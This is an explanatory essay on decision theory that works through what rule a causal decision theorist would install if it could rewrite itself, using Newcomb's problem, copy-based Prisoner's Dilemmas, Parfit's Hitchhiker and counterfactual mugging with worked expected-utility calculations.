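# What a causal decision theorist would self-modify into

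## What is causal decision theory, and what does it mean for an agent to rewrite itself?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The two theories usually agree, because an act is usually good news about an outcome only when it helps cause that outcome. They disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to one such case, Newcomb's problem, and they still disagree about whether CDT gives the right answer to it.

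Discussions of CDT mostly take the agent's way of deciding as given, but some agents could change theirs. A person can train a habit, and a computer program that can edit its own source code could replace the part that makes its decisions. Suppose such an agent follows CDT and asks which decision rule it would be best to have from now on. The rule it would pick, nicknamed "son-of-CDT", generally differs from CDT, and critics and defenders of CDT draw opposite lessons from that.

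### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast which it would be, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

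| | Agent leaves the clear box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full (one-boxing was forecast) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty (two-boxing was forecast) | $0 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the money is already in place. In either row, the right-hand column pays $1,000 more than the left-hand one, and nothing the agent does now can change which row it is in. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. The case for one-boxing is that people who take one box almost always leave with a million dollars, while those who take two almost always leave with a thousand, and the agent has no reason to expect to be an exception.

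Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a person facing such a predictor still does better by taking the extra $1,000. They hold that this is true even if the predictor is infallible, because a one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that the problem penalizes two-boxing and not rationality as such, since anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

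A similar problem can arise without a predictor. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other nothing. These are the payoffs in the table, with the other person's choice in place of the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. A *Newcomb-like problem* is any choice whose payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the chooser that the act does not cause.

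### How the two theories calculate

CDT and EDT both tell an agent to maximize expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Their disagreement is over which probability to use. For an act *a* and possible outcomes *o*, with U(*o*) for the utility of an outcome:

EDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

CDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

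P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability: how likely *o* is, given that we learn the agent does *a*. P(*o* | do(*a*)) is how likely *o* would be if an outside intervention set the act to *a*. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. We evaluate the first by treating Oswald's innocence as new information and revising our other beliefs to fit, and the second by imagining that Oswald acted differently and working out what would have followed.

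The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how CDT uses such a diagram. To evaluate an option, one cuts every arrow leading into the point that stands for the agent's act, sets that point to the option, and recalculates everything downstream. This is a *causal intervention*. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's character influences both the act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Cutting the arrow from character to act removes the link between act and box, so the probability that the box is full is the same for every act. CDT has several other formulations, some without diagrams, but they give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

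Now let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. EDT evaluates one-boxing on the supposition that the agent one-boxes, in which case the box is 99% likely to be full:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, so the argument does not require a near-perfect one.

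For CDT, write *p* for the probability that the opaque box is full. An intervention on the act leaves *p* alone, so it appears in both lines:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, though it does affect how much the agent expects to get. An agent that knows it follows CDT can foresee that it will two-box, so it should set *p* at about 0.01. It then expects about $11,000 from two-boxing and about $10,000 from one-boxing.

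Much of the support for CDT comes from cases where acting for the sake of good news looks foolish. In the imaginary smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both causes cancer and makes people love smoking, so smoking is bad news about one's health. Under standard EDT, a person who would enjoy smoking should abstain, while under CDT they should smoke. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes agreement with CDT here as apparently universal, at least where the lesion works through the desire to smoke. Some defenders of EDT argue that a person who has noticed the desire already has the bad news and may as well smoke, though the same defense tends to make their theory two-box in Newcomb's problem.

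A third family, the *logical decision theories*, aims to recommend both one-boxing and smoking. On these theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. Two working calculators given the same sum must show the same answer although neither affects the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent and an accurate model of it are related in the same way. Their own version, functional decision theory, therefore intervenes on the output of the decision procedure instead of on the physical act. The prediction changes with that output, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the theory permits smoking. However, it is hard to say what the intervention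 means. If a procedure in fact outputs "two boxes", it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would have happened had it output "one box" means supposing something logically impossible. There is no agreed formalization of these *logical counterfactuals*. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of the logical dependencies, and they call the problem of how to draw one perhaps the largest open question for their theory. This leaves the theory's recommendations uncertain in some cases. For example, *When to take one box, when to take two* raises the possibility that functional decision theory recommends two-boxing when the predictor merely sorts people into categories.

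Philosophers remain divided. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, last surveyed them in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, 31% favored one-boxing, and roughly 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Two-boxing is much more popular among decision theorists. Of the 48 who answered, 73% preferred it and 21% preferred one-boxing. That is a small group, but CDT's verdict is the majority view among the people who have studied the problem most.

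### Choosing a decision rule

A causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position. It is consistent because cultivating the disposition is a separate, earlier act that may influence the predictor, while taking the boxes happens too late to do so.

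Adopting a decision rule is an early act of the same sort. Soares and Fallenstein, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, observe that the question of which procedure to use "is itself a decision problem". Nothing in CDT restricts it to choices about boxes, so one can put decision rules where the acts used to be. For a rule *r*:

expected utility of installing *r* = Σ P(*o* | do(install *r*)) × U(*o*)

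As before, we set the rule by hand, recalculate everything that installing it causally affects, and leave the rest as it was. These effects include all the agent's later acts and anything other people do because they have examined the agent in its new state. CDT can therefore score every decision rule, including CDT, by the effects of having it. Philosophers call a rule *self-recommending* if it ranks first by its own scoring.

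*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) works through a calculation of this kind for Newcomb's problem. Its causal diagram has a separate variable for the decision theory an agent follows, with an arrow to the act and possibly another to the prediction. Sjölander compares the average payoff if everyone followed CDT with the average payoff if everyone followed EDT, assuming that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. With the standard payoffs, moving everyone from CDT to EDT costs each agent the $1,000 in the clear box. It also lowers the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by some amount Δ, which adds Δ × $1,000,000 to the average payoff. EDT therefore does better if Δ is greater than 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

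The size of Δ depends on what the predictor looks at. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education will make the same forecast whatever decision theory a person has been given, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the predictor studies body language or brain activity, which a change of theory could alter, Δ may be close to 1. Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who might promote a decision theory through teaching or regulation, but the same arithmetic applies to a single agent choosing a rule for itself. The arithmetic uses only causal effects, so a follower of CDT has no grounds for rejecting it.

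### What the rewrite involves

*The rewrite* is the moment when a causal reasoner replaces its own decision rule. People change their habits slowly and with effort, and often return to their old ones. A few idealizations remove these difficulties, so that any flaw in the new rule comes from the reasoning that chose it.

The rewrite takes no effort or resources. Real commitments can require both, as well as foresight, and an agent might keep a poor rule simply because switching to a better one was too demanding. The agent can install any rule, and the old rule then no longer affects what it does. The new rule can be a *policy*, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The rewrite also lasts. Otherwise, an agent that had made itself a one-boxer could change back once the predictor had left, and CDT would recommend doing so. A competent predictor would foresee this and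 leave the opaque box empty.

Finally, the agent keeps its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes self-modification that changes how an agent will act in future, but not its utility function or beliefs, from self-modification that changes the utility function. The rewrite considered here is of the first kind. An agent would normally choose to keep its goals anyway, because it judges a proposed change by its present goals, and a future self with different goals would usually serve those worse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that, in one formal model, a self-modifying agent will not choose to alter its utility function. Exceptions can arise if other people reward an agent for having particular desires, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take.

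Under these conditions, rewriting oneself and building a successor with the same goals are the same choice. Suppose that, instead of editing its own rule, the agent builds a second agent, gives it the new rule, and hands over every later decision. The new rule then produces the same acts from the same moment on, and because CDT values options only by their effects, it must value these two equally. Researchers on what they call the tiling problem already treat them together. The project description *seeking collaborators* explains that they study when one agent, the predecessor, will deliberately modify another, the successor, and that they usually picture the two as one agent at different times. "The same goals" includes whose interests the goals concern, so an agent that cares only about its own bank balance builds a successor that works to fill the original agent's account.

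## Why would a causal reasoner stop using causal decision theory?

A causal reasoner that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has a reason to rewrite itself, provided it can do so before the predictor examines it. Suppose the agent can change its decision rule at 7:00, the predictor scans its source code at 7:30 and then fills the boxes, and the agent chooses at 8:00. The rule it installs at 7:00 affects both its choice at 8:00 and what the scan finds, which in turn affects what goes into the opaque box. A commenter on the 2014 essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes much the same sequence and notes that no effect in it has to come before its cause.

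### What the rewrite is worth

The formula for scoring decision rules applies directly. Write *p* for the predictor's accuracy, and assume that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that makes itself a one-boxer will find the opaque box full if the predictor reads it correctly, and empty otherwise. An agent that leaves itself alone will take both boxes at 8:00. It gets the $1,000 in any case, and the million only if the predictor makes a mistake:

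Become a one-boxer: *p* × $1,000,000

Stay as it is: $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

The rewrite therefore gains the agent an expected (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the gain is $199,000. At 99%, the expected payoffs are $990,000 with the rewrite and $11,000 without it, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to change its rule.

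These are the same figures that EDT yielded for the acts themselves. CDT also yields them at 7:00, because the agent's rule is one of the causes of the prediction. The rewrite raises the probability of a full box by 2*p* − 1, which is the Δ in Sjölander's calculation.

The agent need not be sure that a predictor will turn up. If it thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, the rewrite is still worth about $98, and by assumption it costs nothing. But an agent that prepares for such remote possibilities also has to consider predictors that follow other rules. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes one who offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this new case, since doing so does not count against them. An agent that has made itself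 a one-boxer for the original problem therefore leaves with $1,000, instead of the $1,001,000 it would have received without the change.

With infallible predictors, the one-boxing rule gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Schwarz's reversed version. An agent that doesn't know which problem it will face therefore expects to gain from the rule only if it considers the original at least slightly more likely than the reverse. Schwarz thinks we cannot say which is more likely without knowing more about the world. A reader of the post replies that people constantly offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, whereas few people punish trustworthiness. Schwarz agrees that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, but points out that people also care about integrity, reputation and each other.

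### Before and after copying

A copy can create the same incentive as a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will play this game once against a copy of itself, with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
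|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent can rewrite itself at t=1. Someone copies it at t=2. At t=3 the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves separately, and at t=4 they play.

At t=1 there is only one agent, and the copy will have whatever decision rule the agent has when it is copied. If the agent keeps CDT, both players will defect at t=4 and it will receive 1. If it installs a rule of cooperating with the copy, both will cooperate and it will receive 2. The rewrite causes the higher payoff, so CDT recommends it.

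Now suppose that the agent missed this opportunity and reaches t=3 still following CDT. The copy exists, and nothing that the agent does to its own code will alter the copy's. Let *c* be the probability that the copy cooperates:

Rewrite to cooperate: 2 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c*

Keep CDT and defect: 3 × *c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c* + 1

Keeping CDT yields 1 more than the rewrite for every value of *c*, so the agent refuses the rewrite. The copy does the same calculation and also refuses, and each receives 1. Both know they will decide alike, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because after t=2 neither player's decision causes the other's. At t=1, the agent was choosing something that would causally affect both decisions.

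The argument for rewriting at t=1 assumes that the shared rule cannot depend on which agent is the original and which is the copy. If it could, an agent that cared only about the original's payoff would get a higher payoff, 3, by installing a rule that makes the copy cooperate and the original defect. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* addresses this loophole in its own version of the game, where one player is red and the other green. It proposes a deterministic program that ignores the players' colors.

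Cooperation can be worthwhile even if the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it is also prudent against an opponent who is certain to make the same choice 90% of the time. If copying at t=2 preserves the agent's choice with that reliability, a cooperating rule is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at t=1, and a defecting rule is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the rewrite stops being worthwhile when the chance of a match falls to 75%. This condition is much stricter than in Newcomb's problem, where the prize for a favorable prediction is a thousand times the contents of the clear box.

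The rewrite has to last here too. An agent that rewrote itself to cooperate at t=1 but still used CDT to decide on later rewrites would switch back at t=3, because defecting against a cooperative copy yields 3 instead of 2. The copy would do the same, so each would get 1.

Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would follow from each option. Between t=1 and t=3 the agent's preferences stay the same, but its optimization target changes because it works out causal effects from a later starting point. At t=1 the agent can foresee this change and calculate what it will lose as a result, so CDT recommends preventing the change.

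### Hiring a gunman and sending him away

An agent that cannot edit its own code might pay someone else to constrain it. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's predictor pays an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot if the agent takes the clear box. Once the boxes are in place, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, and does so.

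CDT recommends both paying to hire the assistant and paying to dismiss the assistant later. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an effective threat raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so even $100,000 would be worth paying for it. At 8:00 the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Dismissing the assistant then costs $100 and lets the agent take an extra $1,000, so the agent gains $900 whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent would pay even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen the dismissal and left the box empty. In that case, an agent that paid $100 each time would go home with $800, which is $200 less than if it had never hired the assistant.

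The agent makes both payments only because the second offer comes as a surprise. If it had expected the offer, it would also have expected to accept it, so an assistant it could dismiss would have been useless. It would have looked for one who would refuse to leave. Philosophers call a commitment *binding* if the agent cannot later get out of it. The rewrite is binding in this sense because we assume that it lasts.

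The agent's goals are the same at 7:00 and at 8:00, but its choice at 8:00 can affect fewer events. At both times it wants more money and would rank any two outcomes in the same order. It has also learned nothing unexpected about the predictor, since it knew at 7:00 that a scan was coming and how accurate the forecast would be. At 7:00 its choice can affect the result of the scan, the forecast, the contents of the box and the act at 8:00. By 8:00 it can affect only the act and its consequences. In the formula for expected utility, the values U(*o*) have not changed, but the intervention falls on a later point in the causal diagram and leaves everything before it in place. Arbital calls this *dynamic inconsistency*, because what the agent wants at 7:00 to do at 8:00 differs from what it wants to do once 8:00 comes.

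Economists know this pattern well. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* (2022) compares it with wanting one's future self to eat only half a cookie, then eating all of it once it is on the table. That comparison is loose, because the sight of food may change what a person wants. The essay's other example, monetary policy, is closer. A central bank wants firms and workers to expect low inflation. Once they have set prices and wages on that expectation, the bank can raise employment for a while by allowing more inflation than it promised. If they foresee this, they expect high inflation from the start, and the bank gets high inflation with no gain in employment. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed the bank's problem in 1977, and others later noticed that the bank ranks its possible outcomes exactly as the player in Newcomb's problem does. Low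 expected inflation corresponds to the opaque box being full, and breaking the promise corresponds to taking both boxes.

The essay concludes that "one box or two?" has no answer until someone specifies when the agent is deciding. It adds that in games where each player submits a computer program that the other can read, programs can secure cooperation, but only because submitting one is a commitment. If players could revise their programs after they were read, they would be in the same position as the agent and its copy at t=3.

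A causal reasoner may pay to escape its own later choice even when it has no influence over the prediction. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each on Tuesday and lets the buyer take at most one. On Sunday she put $3 in every box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3, and the buyer must give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of containing it. On Tuesday, CDT values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so the buyer buys. On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that otherwise it will buy a box, which will contain the $3 only 25% of the time, for an average loss of $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers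 and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer therefore treats Tuesday's purchase like any other uncertain event and takes into account what it would reveal about the boxes. On Tuesday, the purchase is the buyer's own act, so CDT excludes that information. The gunman's employer changes its reasoning in the same way. At 7:00 it forecasts that it will take both boxes and that the predictor will know this. By 8:00 it is evaluating the act as an intervention, so it no longer considers the predictor's knowledge when comparing its options.

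### Burgess's two stages

Some defenders of two-boxing accept this change of advice and make it part of their solution to Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Simon Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gained the information used for the forecast, and the second is everything after that. During the first stage, a person can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and should commit to one-boxing to make this as likely as possible. During the second, the rational choice is to take both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein cite Burgess for the point that CDT recommends paying for the chance to commit in advance.

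The second stage begins when the predictor scans the agent, even if it fills the boxes later. If the predictor scans the agent at 7:30 and fills the boxes at 7:45, an agent that first hears of the problem at 7:40 is too late to affect the forecast by rewriting itself.

For the second stage, Burgess distinguishes two methods of calculating an act's expected outcome. The first method uses evidence that the agent would have only if it performed the act. Taking one box would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen it, so by this method one-boxers can expect to do well. Burgess objects that an agent who is still deliberating does not have this evidence and is merely supposing it. The second method uses only the evidence that the agent has while deliberating. This evidence is the same for both acts, so two-boxing always has the better expected outcome.

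Both sides of the debate accept Burgess's advice for the first stage. Even Schwarz, who does not think that anyone can rationally decide to one-box, calls it "uncontroversial" that a person who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. These positions are compatible because an agent that has bound itself makes no decision when the boxes arrive. Schwarz describes such an agent as having turned its future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without consulting its information and goals at the time. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing without having decided to do so in front of the boxes. The two sides disagree about whether it counts against a theory that it gives its followers a reason to replace it.

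The power to bind oneself also does harm in some cases. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz combines a variant of Newcomb's problem with a bet. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent may also let a coin decide, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. Before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on error wins $75 or loses $25.

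An agent that takes these choices one at a time can one-box, since the clear box offers nothing extra, and then bet that the predictor was right, collecting $125. An agent that can fix both choices at the start cannot settle on this plan. If it expected to one-box, it would also expect the $100 to be there, and CDT would then favor taking both boxes and betting on an error, for $175. On the version of CDT that Schwarz considers, the only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on an error. This leaves an even chance that the opaque box is empty and earns $75 on average. The additional control hurts the agent here because the predictor has already responded to it. By contrast, when an agent rewrites itself before it is scanned or copied, the prediction or the copy depends on the rule it has installed.

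## What rule would it write for itself?

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at time *t*. For each policy π, it works out what would happen if it installed π, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The successor's policy is therefore the π that maximizes

Σ Pₜ(*o* | do(my future code = π)) × U(*o*)

where Pₜ stands for the agent's beliefs at *t*. From then on, when the successor observes *x*, it performs π(*x*), the act that the policy assigns to *x*. This is the earlier formula for scoring decision rules, with complete policies as the options and a date attached to the beliefs.

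Arbital sets *t* at 7:00 in the morning and imagines a predictor who makes a forecast at 9:00, using a brain scan from either 6:00 or 8:00. To put numbers on the example, suppose that the forecast is 99% accurate, that the agent considers the two scan times equally likely, and that it will learn which scan the predictor used before it chooses its boxes. Let *q* be the agent's probability at 7:00 that the opaque box will be full if the predictor uses the 6:00 scan. The agent has four policies to compare:

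| Policy | Expected payoff after an 8:00 scan | Expected payoff after a 6:00 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| One-box only after an 8:00 scan | $990,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| One-box only after a 6:00 scan | $11,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The second policy is best whatever *q* is. The 8:00 scan will pick up whatever the agent installs at 7:00, but nothing the agent does at 7:00 can change a scan from 6:00. A prediction is *new* if it is based on information about the agent that the rewrite causally affects, and *old* if it is based on information that the rewrite cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, the successor one-boxes if the prediction is new and two-boxes if it is old.

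The predictor can know just as much about the agent in the 6:00 case. Arbital points out that a predictor with the earlier scan foresees the rewrite, so it expects the agent to face the boxes with the same code either way.

The agent would install a logical decision theory with an exception for old predictions, even though a predictor who could tell at 6:00 that it was about to become a one-boxer in every case would fill the box. CDT does not count this as a benefit of dropping the exception, because the rewrite does not cause the forecast. CDT uses the same *q* for every policy, so two-boxing on old predictions appears to gain an extra $1,000. With an even chance of each scan, the exception is worth $500 to the agent at 7:00.

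In ordinary matters the successor behaves just as CDT would. If nobody predicts or copies the agent, its policy has no influence on the evidence it will face, and what follows an observation *x* depends only on the act π(*x*). The expected utility of a policy then splits into a separate term for each observation:

Σ Pₜ(*x*) × (expected utility of doing π(*x*), given *x*)

The agent can maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each *x* separately, which is what CDT would do on observing *x*. For example, both the successor and its predecessor take an umbrella when they see rain. Their choices differ only where the act assigned to one observation affects something besides what follows that observation, such as a prediction of the agent's behavior. An agent certain it would never meet a Newcomb-like problem would gain nothing from rewriting itself.

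No real agent could compare all its policies one by one. With only 20 yes-or-no observations there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers, and with two acts available after each sequence, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 policies. Instead of a full list of acts, the agent could install an instruction to work out, whenever a choice comes up, which act belongs to the best policy, judged by its beliefs at 7:00. The successor would have to keep a record of those beliefs, but the agent would not have to foresee particular problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, considers an agent that expects a Newcomb-like problem without knowing its exact form, and concludes that it would have to give itself a disposition that generally earns high rewards in such problems. The instruction is one way to do this for new predictions.

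### A coin that has already landed

A policy can require an act that no longer benefits the agent. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone lost in the desert and offers a ride into town in exchange for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Arbital supposes that the traveler values survival at $1,000,000. If a causal reasoner can rewrite itself before the driver questions it, adopting a policy of paying causes the rescue and is worth $999,000. Once in town, the rewritten agent pays even though the driver can no longer leave it in the desert.

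The hitchhiker pays for something it has received, but in *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posed on the discussion forum LessWrong in March 2009, the agent pays and gets nothing in return. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 if asked.

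Let the coin land at 6:45, out of the agent's sight. The agent rewrites itself at 7:00, an infallible predictor scans it at 7:30, and at 8:00 the predictor either asks for the money or hands over the prize. At 7:00 the two policies are worth:

Pay if asked: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: $0

The agent installs the policy of paying. If the coin fell heads, the successor learns this at 8:00 and hands over $100, knowing it will get nothing in return. An agent still following CDT would refuse, because by 8:00 the payment has no good effects.

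If the coin landed tails, the rewrite causes the predictor to find a policy of paying at 7:30 and so give the agent $10,000. The agent has not seen the coin at 7:00, so it gives tails a probability of one half, just as it would if the toss were still to come. The calculation does not require the rewrite to change how the coin landed, which it cannot do.

If the agent had seen the coin land heads before 7:00, it would install the opposite policy. It would then be certain that no prize was coming, so paying would be worth −$100 and refusing $0. The prediction is as new as before, but the agent's beliefs are different. Partial information has less effect than one might expect. Let *r* be the agent's probability at 7:00 that the coin fell heads:

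Pay if asked: (1 − *r*) × $10,000 − *r* × $100

This is positive as long as *r* is below about 0.990. An agent that glimpsed the coin and was 95% sure of heads would still install the paying policy, because it would expect to gain $405.

Finally, suppose that the coin is unseen but the predictor relies on a scan from 6:30. The agent's chance of receiving the prize is then the same whichever policy it installs, and the paying policy costs $50 on average, so it installs refusal. The successor pays only if the coin was unseen and the prediction is new:

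| | Scan after 7:00 | Scan before 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin unseen at 7:00 | Pays | Refuses |
| Agent saw heads before 7:00 | Refuses | Refuses |

The rows of the table differ in Pₜ, the beliefs the agent uses to weigh the possibilities, and the columns differ in what the intervention do(my future code = π) can affect. The top left entry doesn't require an infallible predictor. With an unseen fair coin, the paying policy is better if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

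### The history of the rule and its name

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 31, 2008) already describes a two-boxing AI that rewrites itself to one-box, but does not cover how the rewritten AI would deal with predictors who had examined it before the rewrite.

On August 19, 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that CDT with the power of self-modification turns into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT" (timeless decision theory). He listed this among results that the post leaves out, so he gave no derivation. In a version from forum discussions, an AI that starts up on July 11, 2018 handles a Newcomb-like problem differently if the problem arose from causal contact with the AI after that day. One commenter called the rule "CDT++". Soares and Fallenstein, whose paper first appeared as a technical report in 2014, derived the rule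 without naming it. According to Arbital, logical decision theorists call it "Son-of-CDT".

Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of a whole policy in 1994, and describe this as the first of two ideas behind Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The second is to choose as if setting the output of one's algorithm, as all logical decision theories do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai describes an AI that has its own source code and a string X recording all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. An updateless agent chooses the best mapping from possible X's to Y's and only then looks up its actual X. Son-of-CDT also chooses a whole policy, but it keeps causal interventions in place of the second idea.

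### Do the different statements agree?

Soares and Fallenstein say that CDT at *t* would have an agent "forevermore optimize according to what would have been the best action" under a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. This matches the formula, with two clarifications. First, the intervention has to be on the agent's code at *t*. If the agent drew its causal diagram at 7:00 but intervened on the act of taking the boxes after 9:00, the intervention wouldn't affect the 8:00 scan, and the agent would two-box. Second, the agent has to compare policies, because an agent that compared single acts after seeing the coin would refuse to pay. Soares and Fallenstein also make this second point, writing that policy selection is essentially what CDT would prescribe to stop its optimization target from drifting.

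Arbital's summary of the rule is "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", where LDT stands for logical decision theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this successor cooperates with a clone made after 7:00 and defects against one made earlier, even if the earlier clone also rewrites itself at 7:00 and ends up with the same decision rule. The formula gives the same results here, but in some other cases the summary gives the wrong answer or none.

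The summary differs from the formula in referring to time rather than causation. Suppose someone saves the agent's code to a disk at 6:00 and starts a copy at 8:00. The copy begins running after the rewrite, but the rewrite has not affected it, so the successor defects against it. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a separate short article, avoids this problem by describing the successor as acting as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation.

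Even this can mislead. If the successor sends the restarted copy a postcard at 8:30, everything the copy does afterward is trivially downstream of the successor's creation, but the resemblance between them still dates from 6:00. The formula counts only how the copy's choice would change if one policy were installed instead of another, and a postcard might make no difference to that.

Arbital's summary also doesn't specify which starting beliefs the logical decision theory should use. If the agent saw the coin land heads before 7:00 and the predictor scanned it at 7:30, the correlation between its act and the forecast arose after 7:00, so the summary calls for a logical decision theory. An updateless theory whose starting beliefs predate the coin toss would pay the $100, but the successor refuses. If the agent had not seen the coin by 7:00, a logical theory that takes its observations into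 account before choosing would refuse to pay, but the successor pays. To match the formula in both cases, the logical theory has to choose whole policies and evaluate them with the agent's beliefs at 7:00.

### When others reward a way of reasoning

So far the agent's code has mattered only through the policy it carries out. But two programs can produce the same act for every observation through different calculations, and someone might reward the difference. Arbital describes a being called Upsilon, who fills the opaque box only for agents that choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by picking the alphabetically first option. An agent that takes one box for any other reason finds that box empty.

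If a causal reasoner expects Upsilon to inspect its code at 7:30, it should install alphabetical reasoning at 7:00, because doing so causes Upsilon to put in the million. To cover such cases, the formula has to range over programs instead of policies. How much the agent changes depends on what Upsilon checks. If Upsilon looks only at how the agent makes this one choice, the successor can make that choice alphabetically and reason normally the rest of the time. If Upsilon requires the agent to decide *everything* alphabetically, the agent has to compare the expected prize with what it would lose by making all its other decisions that way. With a 1% chance of meeting Upsilon, the expected prize is about $10,000, and the agent would probably lose more than that over a lifetime of alphabetical choices.

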